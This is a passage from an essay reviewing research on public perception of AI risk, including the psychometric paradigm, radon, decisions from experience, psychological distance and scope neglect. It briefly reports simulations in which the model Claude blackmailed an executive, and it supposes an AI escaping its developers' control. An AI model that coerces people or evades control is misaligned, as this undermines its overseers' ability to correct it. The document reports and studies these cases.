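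The 96.4% is suspiciously high. It comes from averages over many people, which removes most of the noise, and the questions about risk, benefit and value may also have largely measured one underlying attitude. Brauner and colleagues note that people commonly see risky technologies as less beneficial and safe ones as more so, although many dangerous things, like surgery, are very useful. One explanation is the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge both risk and benefit by their overall feeling about a thing, so that those who like nuclear power judge it to be both safe and useful. In experiments that Melissa Finucane, Slovic and others published in 2000, the inverse relation between perceived risk and benefit grew stronger when people had to answer quickly, as one would expect if they were relying on a feeling.

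The 1978 study and its replication found no such relation. In 2013, perceived benefit was almost unrelated to perceived risk across the 30 hazards. But in both studies, one group rated risk and another rated benefit, and researchers told each group to ignore the other factor. An overall feeling therefore had much less opportunity to influence both answers than it does in a poll about AI, where pollsters usually ask the same person all the questions within a few minutes.

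### How far to trust the method

The psychometric paradigm explains differences between hazards much better than it explains differences between people. Slovic and colleagues showed this with their own data from 95 laypeople. Across hazards, average dread had a correlation of 0.68 with average perceived risk, so more dreaded hazards seemed riskier. Among people rating the same hazard, the correlation between dread and perceived risk averaged only 0.19. For fatality of consequences, the corresponding correlations were 0.71 and 0.26.

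People make careless errors on long questionnaires, and some avoid extreme numbers while others favour them. Averaging cancels out much of this noise, but it remains in individual answers and weakens any correlation. There are also no differences to explain when everyone agrees about a hazard. Slovic and colleagues point to a 1982 study of nuclear power by Gardner and others, who deliberately sought people likely to disagree. They recruited 367 respondents, including environmentalists, carwash attendants and nuclear engineers, and found many of the relationships that had appeared across hazards. The theory therefore seems to apply to individuals, but only loosely. Dread may help predict which AI harms will alarm the public, but it will be less useful for predicting which individuals will write to Congress.

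An average can also hide distinct groups. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) used the pattern of answers to nine questions about AI to sort 5,255 American adults from a 2024 Pew survey into four groups. They named these Concerned Pragmatists (43%), Extreme Alarm (29%), Moderate Skeptics (17.5%) and AI Ambivalent (11%). Groups that were more concerned about AI also rated speeding, drunk driving and other road hazards in their communities as more serious, which nothing about AI itself can explain. Some people may see more danger everywhere, or give stronger answers to every survey question. Ratings of AI's newness or controllability can't distinguish between these explanations.

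Another weakness is that researchers choose the scales. Respondents asked to rate a hazard's threat to future generations will give a number even if they have never thought about it. Slovic and colleagues mention a study in which Earle and Lindell asked open questions about industrial facilities instead, and nobody brought up future generations. In another study, by Johnson and Tversky, people judged homicide to be similar to war and terrorism, although its ratings on the standard scales were very different from theirs.

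In the Basel data, Hussain and colleagues raised the share of variation they could predict from 81.8% to 91.0% by adding information from free association, in which people say the first words that come to mind when they see a cue such as "flood". What a hazard brings to mind evidently matters in ways that the nine ratings do not capture. The ratings could miss a great deal about AI, since the term might make one person think of homework and another, like Theusch, think of *The Terminator*.

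The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg made the more damaging criticism that dread partly restates perceived risk, so predicting one from the other shows little. Someone who says that they dread nuclear power and that it is very risky may be giving the researcher the same judgment twice. Ratings of how fatal a hazard is have the same problem, because the risk question was about the chance of dying. On this view, dread does little to explain why people think AI is risky.

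Sjöberg is right that the correlations alone cannot show that dread causes perceived risk. But the ratings of dread and risk cannot simply measure the same thing, or their correlation within hazards would be far higher than 0.19. Noise cannot fully explain the low figure, because in the same data perceived risk correlated at 0.43 with the desire to reduce it. People who thought a hazard riskier than others did were fairly likely to want it reduced, but only slightly more likely to say they dreaded it. The prediction also does not rest entirely on the dread question, because the Basel model used all nine qualities, and some of them, such as whether exposure is voluntary, are far from restatements of risk.

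Fox-Glassman and Weber found that the 30 hazards fell in nearly the same order of risk as in 1978, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two rankings. This shows that the pattern is stable, but replication can't answer Sjöberg's objection, because a circular relationship would be stable too. When they predicted risk from all nine qualities at once, dread added nothing significant, while control, newness, voluntariness and public knowledge did. With only 30 hazards and nine overlapping qualities, however, it is hard to separate the effects, so this result is weak evidence of which qualities matter most.

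An experiment could better test whether a hazard's qualities make people see it as riskier, or whether rating those qualities is just another way of reporting perceived risk. Slovic and colleagues proposed inventing hazards whose qualities vary independently, so that a researcher can change one and hold the rest fixed, though they admitted that some combinations might be too strange or abstract to judge. Plausible ones would be fairly easy to write for AI. Everyone could read about the same system failure with the same number of deaths, but some would learn that the victims died together and others that they died one at a time over a year. Half of each group could also learn that the operators had a working off switch. If people judged the failure riskier when the deaths came all at once or the operators could not stop it, those qualities would be causes of perceived risk.

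## Invisible harms and learning from experience

In an experiment on system failures, the researcher tells participants what went wrong and how many people died. Outside the laboratory, people often have to find this out for themselves, and with AI they may be unable to. One of the qualities behind the unknown-risk factor is that a harm is hard to observe, but harms can go unnoticed for different reasons.

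People harmed by AI sometimes don't notice, as when a screening program marks down a job applicant because of her age. Curtis, Gillespie and Lockey (2022), in *AI-deploying organizations are key to addressing ‘perfect storm’ of AI risks*, warn that people may never know if an algorithm made a biased or faulty decision about them. In their survey of over 6,000 people in five Western countries, 75% used social media but only 41% knew that it used AI. The survey predates ChatGPT, and awareness has probably risen since. But an applicant who knows that many companies use AI still can't tell whether it was used to screen her application.

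In other cases the victim knows about the harm but not its cause. A man who loses his savings to a voice-cloning scam may believe that a skilled human mimic called him. He will be as alarmed as any other victim, but about fraud rather than AI.

Finally, some harms cannot be seen because they have not happened, as with the loss of control over AI. An auditor who compares thousands of applications can detect discrimination that no single applicant could, and an expert with a recording may be able to identify a cloned voice, but neither can count catastrophes that have not yet occurred.

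People can still object to a harm they can't see. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 76% of American adults want employers to disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants, and fewer than 6% disagree. Wanting disclosure takes no effort, however. Responses to radon, an older invisible hazard, show what people do when protection takes some effort.

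### What happened when campaigners made radon visible

Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. It has no colour, smell or taste, and the lung cancer it can cause takes many years to develop. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2026) estimates that radon kills about 21,000 Americans a year, which makes it the country's second-leading cause of lung cancer after smoking. Patients with lung cancer cannot prove that radon caused their tumours.

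Hevey (2017), in *Radon Risk and Remediation*, explains why so few people worry about radon. Nothing reminds them that the gas is there, and they may live with it for decades without symptoms. Radon is also natural, and people tend to fear technological threats more. When researchers offered free tests to residents of one area with high radon levels, fewer than 40% accepted.

In early 1988 a television station, a supermarket chain and a testing company ran a radon campaign in the Washington, D.C. area. The station broadcast special reports, and the supermarkets sold test kits at half price, for $4.75. People bought about 100,000 of them. Doyle, McClelland and colleagues (1990), in *An Evaluation of Strategies for Promoting Effective Radon Mitigation*, surveyed households that had returned kits, typically about nine months after they tested. They used the answers and sales figures to estimate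 how many single-family homes above the EPA's action level, 4 picocuries of radioactivity per litre of air, had completed each step towards fixing the problem.

| Step | Homes | Share of homes at the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Had radon above the action level | 381,714 | – |
| Bought a test kit | 24,811 | 6.5% |
| Returned it for analysis | 13,845 | 55.8% |
| Said they had acted to reduce radon | 2,043 | 14.8% |
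| Had spent money and could name their method | 1,093 | 53.5% |
| Tested again to check that it had worked | 376 | 34.4% |

About one home in a thousand reached the last step, a confirmed repair. That figure is doubtful, partly because people who suspected high radon may have been more likely to test, which would inflate the estimate of homes needing repair. But Doyle and colleagues calculated that even if the true share of homes buying kits was ten times higher, only about 1% would have confirmed a repair.

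People who received a test result did respond to the level of danger, even though they could not sense it. Twelve percent of households with readings from 4 to 20 said they had acted, compared with 52.5% of those above 50. In the journal version of the study, *Protective Responses to Household Risk*, Doyle, McClelland and colleagues (1991) therefore reject the explanation that people are insensitive to the size of the risk. They suggest that the problem may lie in what people have to do about it. A homeowner must buy a kit, use it, post it, understand the result, choose a repair, pay for it and test again, and can give up at any point.

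Their comparison with home sales supports this view. In Boulder County, Colorado, where there had been no intensive campaign, buyers of over 40% of 303 recently sold homes reported a radon test at the time of sale. Of the tested homes above the action level, 54% were repaired. Overall, Doyle and colleagues put the rate of credible repair at over 21% in Boulder and 0.07% for Washington homes with similar readings. They caution that home buyers are not strictly comparable with a general population. Still, radon was just as invisible in Boulder, but buyers there had an estate agent to prompt them and a seller who wanted to close the deal.

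Radon programmes have achieved more since then. EPA reports that owners have tested tens of millions of homes and fixed millions of them. Some newer measures also protect people who have never thought about radon. Illinois requires builders to use radon-resistant techniques, and Wisconsin requires licensed childcare providers to test for radon.

Making an invisible risk visible can also reassure people too much. *Radon risk maps prompt action in high-risk areas* (2026) describes a study led by Cathy Slavik, in which 2,000 residents of British Columbia each saw one of nine radon maps. People in high-risk areas became more willing to test their homes, whichever map they saw. Non-smokers in the lowest-risk areas became slightly less willing, presumably because they took "low risk" to mean "safe", although any home can accumulate radon. The study measured only intentions, and the Washington campaign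 shows how far what people do can fall short of what they intend. But if a regulator labelled an AI product "low risk", some users might well make the same mistake.

With AI, unlike radon, there are people to blame. Hevey cites an experiment in which people felt more threatened when they read that radon "invades" homes than when they read that it "seeps" into them. Many people already talk about AI as though it had intentions, and they can see that companies profit from it and criminals misuse it. So although radon is a good guide to how long an AI harm could go unnoticed, it is a poor guide to how angry people would be once they learned of it.

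### Learning the odds by sampling

Someone who has lived above radon for twenty years has learned from experience to think her house is harmless. Psychologists call choices based on this kind of learning "decisions from experience." In "decisions from description," people rely instead on a stated list of possible outcomes and their probabilities.

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues compared choices based on description with choices based on experience. They tested 100 students in Haifa, who played for small sums of money. Half of them read descriptions of two options. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could click them as often as they liked, seeing one outcome per click, before making a choice that counted.

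One problem gave students a choice between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Among students who read the odds, 36% gambled, compared with 72% of those who sampled outcomes instead. Twelve of the 25 samplers had seen the large loss less often than its odds implied, and all twelve gambled. Of the 13 who had seen it at least as often as expected, six gambled.

The samplers chose as though the rare event were less likely than it was. Readers tend to do the opposite. In another problem, an 80% chance of 4 points paid more on average than a certain 3, but only 36% of readers preferred the gamble, compared with 88% of samplers. The readers chose as though the 20% chance of getting nothing were larger than it was, but ordinary caution could have had the same effect.

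Much of the difference comes from small samples. The typical student clicked only 15 times per problem, and 78% saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. Hertwig and colleagues illustrate why with 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from a source that produces an event 10% of the time. On average they see it twice, but 392 see it once or never, while only 323 see it three times or more. The students also gave more weight to their latest draws, which are unlikely to include a rare event.

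Later experiments found a smaller gap between readers and samplers. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people and found an average gap of 9.7 percentage points, compared with 36 in the 2004 study. The gap was about 20 points when one option was certain and nearly vanished when both were risky. It arose mainly because people drew small samples, but some of it remained even when the frequencies they had seen were accurate.

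This affects how far the result applies to AI. The laboratory result may describe a person choosing between trusting a chatbot's answer and looking it up quite well, because looking it up is fairly safe. The gap may be much smaller for a voter who must choose between developing AI quickly and holding it back, since either course could go badly.

Weber (2006) used this research in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* to explain why climate change frightened so few people. In her example, parents who read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a certain vaccine may refuse it, while a doctor who has vaccinated thousands of children without trouble recommends it. Weber argues that experience is generally the stronger source of worry, and that most people in 2006 had no noticeable experience of climate change. She expected rare events to cause too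 little concern until they happen and too much just afterwards.

Weber considers description a weaker source of worry than experience, even though people overweight rare events when they read about them in laboratory studies. In those studies, people are told the exact probability of a rare loss and have nothing else to consider. Warnings about AI, however, reach people who are busy with other things, and nobody can give them an agreed probability. Weber also notes that people sometimes ignore small risks they have been told about, as when they decline subsidised flood insurance.

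A poll question about human extinction resembles the laboratory description because it makes people consider an event that rarely comes up in ordinary life. That could be one reason most Americans express concern when a pollster asks about the threat, but hardly any name AI when asked for the country's most important problem. This is a conjecture, since the experiments measured choices between bets, not worry.

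### What a record without failures is worth

Suppose a chatbot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing a user seriously on any given day, and each day is independent of the others. The probability that she sees no failure in n days is

P(no failure) = (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

If a user has an independent 0.1% chance of something going wrong each day, the chance of getting through 100 days without a problem is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. About nine users in ten would truthfully report that nothing had gone wrong, and after 1,000 days about 37% still could.

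A record of 100 days without a failure should barely change a careful user's mind. Suppose she starts out thinking it equally likely that the chatbot never fails and that it fails at a rate of 1 in 1,000. A chatbot that never fails would produce this record with probability 1, and the faulty one would produce it with probability 0.905. Her probability that the chatbot is faulty should therefore fall from 50% to 0.905 ÷ (1 + 0.905), or 47.5%. To rule out that failure rate with 95% confidence, she would need about 3,000 days without a failure. That is over eight years, and the developer would have replaced the model many times by then.

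The calculation also assumes that she notices every failure. If the chatbot gives her bad medical advice and she recovers anyway, she will count that day as a success. If she notices only one failure in five, the chance that she notices none in 100 days rises to 98%.

Pooling many users' experience solves part of this problem. A million people using the chatbot for 100 days would experience about 100,000 failures, and anyone who collected reports of them would soon find the fault. But this works only when failures affect users separately. If an AI system escaped its developers' control, everyone could be affected at once. A million users going 100 days without a problem would then provide only 100 days of evidence about such an escape, rather than 100 million. They might not provide even that, because an escape could depend on abilities that present systems lack, so years of safe help with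 recipes and spreadsheets are very little evidence about the risk.

### Does familiarity calm people?

Safe use might make people feel safe even if it proves little. Weber says daily exposure lowers perceived risk, and cites technical experts, who rate nuclear power as much less risky than the public does. But experts also know more about the technology, and people who fear reactors are unlikely to take jobs in them. If familiarity itself calms people, worry about AI should have fallen as its use spread.

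The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* (2025) reports a test of this idea. Dror Walter and colleagues surveyed a national panel of American adults about AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. People viewed AI scientists most negatively, mainly because they thought AI science was causing unintended consequences. The researchers considered whether this was because AI was new, but views did not significantly improve from 2024 to 2025 as AI became more common in daily life. One year is a short time, though, and opinions of AI scientists are only an indirect measure of perceived risk.

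Other surveys show the same pattern over a longer period. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in summer 2024 to 49% in February 2026, although the question's wording changed slightly. Over nearly the same period, the share who said they were more concerned than excited about AI stayed close to half.

The Rutgers researchers surveyed 5,154 adults in July 2026 and compared them with a sample from late 2024. The share who had used at least one major AI tool rose from 50% to 72%. Confidence that AI would act in the public interest barely changed, at 46%, and the share who said AI made them angry rose from 19% to 30%. Party politics seems to have affected confidence more than using AI did. Confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans, and greater familiarity alone can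 hardly explain why the two parties moved in opposite directions.

Among daily users, 48% were worried about AI, compared with half of all adults. Worried people have a reason to avoid AI, so one would expect a larger difference even if using it did not reassure people. Either avoidance and reassurance both have weak effects, or something about regular use offsets them. Frequent users see more of chatbots' small mistakes, and may also see more clearly which parts of their own jobs AI could do. Many have little choice about using it, since 31% of employed adults say their job requires it, and people generally find involuntary risks harder to accept.

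People who use AI daily are also more confident that they understand it. A Rutgers study found that 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. Yet daily users were barely better at judging whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, getting 49% right compared with 48% for all adults. Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author of the study, concludes that use seems to raise confidence considerably faster than knowledge. The comparison does not prove that use raises confidence, because confident people may be quicker to take up AI. The sample was also not random, though the researchers weighted it to match the population.

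So far, polls of Americans have contradicted the simple prediction that invisible harms and long runs of safe use would leave people unworried. The prediction may hold better for behaviour, which is what the sampling experiments measured. A person can tell a pollster that AI worries her and still stop checking what her chatbot writes after a hundred good answers. She has no experience, good or bad, of a catastrophe that has never happened, so she must rely on what other people describe and what she can imagine.

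## Distance, scale and the difficulty of imagining catastrophe

Imagining a catastrophe may be harder when it feels far away. Psychological distance is how far an event feels from oneself in time, place, social connection or likelihood. An AI catastrophe can seem distant in at least two of these ways, since it may be years off and may never happen. Calling it socially distant is harder, because human extinction would include one's own family.

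According to construal level theory, which the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope developed in the 1990s, people think about distant events in general terms and near ones in detail. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks of well-dressed people celebrating a couple's love, but the day before, she thinks about what to wear and how to get from her hotel to the ceremony. If people think about AI the same way, they would imagine a far-off disaster as "AI destroys humanity" and an imminent one as a particular company losing control of a particular system. Distance would then cause the vagueness, and making the risk feel closer would also make it easier to picture.

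Calderon and colleagues tested the theory on 11,775 people in 78 laboratories. In the experiment on time, participants imagined doing everyday things, such as making a list, either tomorrow or next year. They then chose between two descriptions of each activity, one giving its purpose ("getting organised") and one its method ("writing things down"). The theory predicts that people who imagine next year will choose more of the abstract descriptions, which give the purpose. They chose only slightly more, averaging 9.41 out of 19 compared with 9.09 for tomorrow, a difference of 0.08 standard deviations. The original 1998 experiment had found a difference of 0.92. Distance in place and likelihood had no detectable effect. Social distance had the opposite of the predicted effect, but this disappeared once the researchers accounted for the abstract descriptions sounding more flattering, which made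 people choose them for their friends.

Defenders of the theory blame flaws in the replication. One commentary, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, cites inattentive participants, poor translations and confusing instructions, and reports a new experiment in which distance in time did have an effect. Calderon and colleagues found that about one participant in six failed a comprehension check, though excluding them barely changed the effect sizes. They also acknowledge that their questionnaire captures only some aspects of abstract thinking. But when another team repeated 20 randomly chosen studies with two and a half times as many participants, 19 failed to replicate, according to SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference abstract.

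Distance in time may therefore make people think slightly more abstractly, but the effect looks too small to explain why an AI catastrophe is hard to picture. A more likely reason is that nobody knows how it would happen. If forecasters agreed that it would come next month, most people would be terrified and still have no clear idea what to expect.

### Does climate change feel far away?

Distance could matter even if it has nothing to do with vagueness, because people may care less about harms that will come later or to someone else. Climate campaigners have long worried about this, and many organisations advise them to stress local effects, such as the number of extremely hot days in the audience's town.

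Some evidence supports this advice. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys in which about 40% of Americans reported little or no impact of climate change on their communities and did not expect much in the next 30 years. It also cites studies in which people who saw the problem as socially distant were less concerned and less supportive of climate policy, and others in which learning how it would affect people like themselves increased both concern and support. *Values interact with psychological distance and eco-anxiety to promote climate engagement* notes that people also tend to think climate change will harm others more than themselves. Similarly, Americans predict that AI will destroy jobs but probably not their own.

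*The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (2023), a review by van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, found that most people in the opinion polls it examined thought climate change was happening now and close by. Psychologist Ben Newell's UNSW summary of the review, *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023), adds that the 27 polls came from countries including China, the United States and Britain, and that almost half of Americans already held this belief in 1997. The review also found little evidence, in 30 experimental studies, that making climate change feel closer led people to do more about it. In some studies, the people who thought it affected faraway places were the most willing to support action, perhaps because they worried about the people who lived there.

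The two sets of surveys conflict less than they appear to. A woman in Ohio can believe that climate change is already burning down towns in California but has done little to her own. Her answers would suggest that she sees it as close in a poll about whether it is happening now, and as distant in a poll about her community.

Experiments give better evidence on whether closeness makes people act. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 ways of encouraging climate action among 59,440 people in 63 countries. Making climate change feel closer strengthened belief in it more than any other method, but only by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale, on which the average was already about 86. Participants could then do up to eight pages of a tedious number-sorting task, and the researchers paid for a tree to be planted for each page completed.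 No method got people to do more pages than a control group did, and making climate change feel closer appeared to make them do fewer.

I would not conclude from this that closeness discourages people.

The methods that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so participants may have run out of patience. Still, the experiment provides no evidence that closeness leads people to make an effort.

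Newell also warns that if people keep hearing that everyone else sees climate change as a distant problem, they may wonder why they should bother with it. An article saying that the public does not take AI risk seriously could have the same effect, and judging by the polls, its claim would be wrong.

### Stories about one's own life

Telling people that a danger is near is a fairly weak way to make it feel near. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried a stronger method in *The As-If Machine*. Their software asks a person about their life, then uses a language model to write the opening of a story in which some event disrupts that life. The person continues the story for six or seven minutes. Whenever they pause, the software suggests the next few words, which they can accept or ignore.

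The first experiment, with 1,007 Americans, was about science funding. The main group wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to training grants. In the second, with 894 participants, the main group wrote about a cyberattack on satellites. Each experiment also had two comparison groups. One read a ready-made story on the same subject, and the other used the software to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. Everyone then answered questions about how close the issue felt and what they thought of the policy. The results below are in standard deviations.

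| Effect of co-writing a story | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Felt closeness, compared with reading a story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Felt closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with reading a story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

An effect of 0.54 means that the average co-writer supported satellite security more strongly than about 70% of the people who read the story did. For science funding, the figure was only about 56%. Yet the stories made both issues feel less distant by almost the same amount.

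Ashkinaze and colleagues think the difference arose because people had already made up their minds about science funding. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security in the previous two years, and political ideology predicted attitudes to it better than attitudes to satellite security. The stories also hardly changed attitudes to science funding except among people who knew little about it. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers also changed their questions between the experiments. The first experiment measured attitudes with two items, one of which asked how much American science had benefited the participant over the past decade. A story about a future delay at the doctor's gives people little reason to change their answer to that. The second used seven items on topics such as spending on satellite security and voting against candidates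 who would cut it. A story about a satellite attack could more easily change those answers.

Neither topic was AI risk, and it is hard to say which one AI resembles more. Like science funding, AI is constantly in the news, but few people have firm opinions on how governments should test AI models. If Ashkinaze and colleagues are right, a story might change people's views on testing rules more than their general attitude to AI.

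The 14-month wait helped many participants imagine the effects of funding cuts, but others found it unbelievable, and one called the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". A story about AI taking over the world would probably be even harder to believe. Some participants became so absorbed in their personal predicament that they lost sight of the policy. The researchers asked their questions immediately after the writing, so nobody knows whether the effects lasted until the next day.

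### Two attempts to change minds about AI

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly examines whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it, and reports little or no immediate effect. To check that reading could change opinions at all, the researchers also gave 97 people a "Doomsday" packet. It contained excerpts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a news report about AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and Anthropic's account of simulations in which its model Claude blackmailed an executive.

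After reading this packet, people had a less positive view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The evidence on societal impact was very strong, with the data about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had changed than if they had not. Even a small change can produce a ratio that large, because it measures the strength of the evidence that opinions changed. The results were inconclusive for opinions on whether humans might lose control of AI, a main subject of the reading.

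Hou and colleagues compared readers' answers before and after reading, but had no comparison group that read something else. They also used different questions about safety testing and loss of control the second time. If the later questions on safety testing tended to produce more pessimistic answers, confidence would have appeared to fall whatever people had read. The question about societal impact was the same both times, so that result is more trustworthy. The participants were American online survey-takers with no background in computer science, and Hou and colleagues did not check whether the participants' new opinions lasted.

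In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and then the audience asked questions. In surveys before and after the event, audience members estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the median estimate rose from 50% to 70% among the 89 people whose answers the researchers could match.

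That makes the change sound larger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by only one, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The average estimate rose by about six percentage points, to 56.9%, and 61% of people did not change their answer. People who knew little about the subject were the most likely to raise their estimates. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

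People who go to a lecture with that title on a Wednesday evening are not typical of the public. Before the lecture, 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Only about half of the roughly 180 people who attended are in the matched sample, and some may have given a higher number afterward out of politeness to the speaker. Soares also had an interest in the result because he gave the lecture and co-wrote the study.

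Both tests suggest that an hour of reading or listening can change what people say about AI, at least briefly. Neither measured whether anyone later wrote to a politician or ranked AI above the cost of living. In the climate experiments, the effects showed up in people's opinions but disappeared when acting on them took effort.

### Underestimating growth

People may also misjudge how soon AI will become dangerous. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated in 2025 that the length of the software tasks AI could complete had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster in the most recent data. Suppose the length doubles every four months, and that an AI system can now do tasks that take a skilled person one hour. After two years, there will have been six doublings:

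1 hour × 2⁶ = 64 hours

Someone who sees the first four months add one hour, and adds another hour for each later period, will expect this instead:

1 hour + (6 × 1 hour) = 7 hours

One of them expects AI to do a day's work, and the other expects it to do more than a week and a half's. The tendency to make the lower estimate is called exponential growth bias. In experiments by Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria (1975), people saw a few numbers from a rapidly growing series and were asked to estimate where it would end up. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give an answer below a tenth of the correct one. Explaining exponential growth to them did not improve their estimates.

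The tendency to mistake exponential growth for linear growth can affect political opinions. In March 2020, Joris Lammers and colleagues found that Americans thought the coronavirus was spreading roughly linearly, and that correcting this error increased support for social distancing. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the same bias makes scenarios of rapid AI progress feel unrealistic, so people dismiss them. That may well be true, but they did not test it.

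Everyone could agree that more infections with the virus meant more danger, but it is less clear how much more dangerous an AI system becomes when it can work for 64 hours rather than seven. Exponential trends also end, and people who expect slow progress will be right if this one ends soon. The bias is therefore a good reason to think that people underestimate what happens if the trend continues, but it isn't evidence about whether the trend will continue.

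### Large numbers of victims

Even people who expect a catastrophe may not be much more worried about a huge one than about a large one. This tendency for concern to grow much less than the number of victims is called scope neglect. In the best-known example, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people in the early 1990s how much they would pay to prevent migratory birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

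Each person saw only one of the numbers, and few people know whether 20,000 is a lot of birds. According to the questionnaire, even 200,000 was only about 2% of the population, so people may reasonably have thought all three losses were minor. People usually pay more attention to quantity when they can compare two amounts directly.

Polls about AI can also hide how much worse people think one risk is than another. If "very concerned" is the strongest answer available, a person who gives it for voice-cloning fraud can't give a stronger one for human extinction, even if she thinks extinction is a million times worse. Some apparent scope neglect about AI could therefore come from the limited answer options rather than from how people judge the risks.

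One explanation for scope neglect is psychic numbing, the idea that each additional victim arouses less feeling than the one before, so a death matters less to people when it is one of many. David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues (1997) asked people to imagine running a charitable foundation and to say how many lives a treatment for a disease would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. When the disease killed 15,000 people a year, the median answer was 9,000 lives. When it killed 290,000, the median was 100,000. The first answer works out to about $1,111 per life and the second to $100.

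People seem to have judged a treatment by the share of victims it would save as well as the number. Preventing human extinction from AI would save everybody, so someone who judges by shares should find it more impressive than saving 100,000 people out of 290,000. Psychic numbing therefore doesn't clearly predict that people will neglect extinction. It better explains why a disaster that kills ten million people might not seem ten times as bad as one that kills a million.

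The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to help one particular person more than many anonymous ones. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) paid people $5 to complete a survey, then invited them to donate some of it to fight hunger in Africa. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. Those who read both gave $1.43, so adding the statistics seems to have weakened the appeal of Rokia's story.

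These famous results may not be reliable. Maximilian Maier and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with about 1,000 people and found no advantage for the identified victim. An earlier analysis of many such studies, by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley (2016), found a very small average effect, with a correlation of about 0.05.

If there is an effect, it favours attention to near-term harms. Those harms have identifiable victims, such as Deborah Del Mastro, a mother, and the families of people whose deaths have been linked to chatbots, while nobody has yet died because an AI system escaped human control. But people thinking about a catastrophe can identify themselves as victims. The As-If Machine used this by having people write about themselves.

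### Is extinction uniquely bad?

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would say the greater difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit himself believed the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the war that kills everyone would prevent all the generations that might otherwise have followed.

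Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber put a similar question to the public in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), but their catastrophe killed 80% of people rather than Parfit's 99%. Participants thought that extinction was bad and that society should try to prevent it. But only about 23% of a British sample agreed with Parfit that the step from the lesser catastrophe to extinction was greater than the step from no catastrophe to the lesser one.

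The majority's answer follows from counting deaths, not from scope neglect. The first step kills 80% of people and the second kills the remaining 20%, so by that measure the first is four times as bad. The second step is worse only if the loss of future generations counts for a great deal, and philosophers disagree about whether it does.

People answered other versions of the question differently. About 44% thought the final step was the greater one when the question was about the extinction of zebras, and about 47% did when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. The figure was about 50% when the researchers said that humanity would recover from the lesser catastrophe and have a long future, and about 77% when they added that this future would be much better than the present. Many people therefore care about the long-term future once they consider it. In the original version,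 they seem to have been thinking mainly about the people who would die.

Poll questions about AI and human extinction also usually omit the future that extinction would prevent. Most respondents are therefore probably reacting to the prospect of billions of deaths, which is bad enough to justify concern. But when advocates argue that extinction is far worse than any other disaster because it would end humanity's future, they are using a reason that most people do not think of on their own.

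In a later paper, *How Important Is the End of Humanity?*, Matthew Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked how much priority people would give to preventing extinction. In six studies with 2,541 people in the United States and China, they found that people considered it a global priority and thought society should spend much more on it, but saw it as one important issue among several. The median American estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%, and people said the chance would need to be around 30% before prevention became the highest priority.

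In technical risk assessment, a 5% chance of losing eight billion people counts as 400 million expected deaths. On that basis, 30% is a very high threshold. The participants may have doubted that extra money would reduce the risk by much, or felt that people who are suffering now have a stronger claim. Arguments did little to change their judgement. Their answers help explain why so few Americans put AI at the top of their list even though most are concerned about extinction.

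### Do people reject reminders of death?

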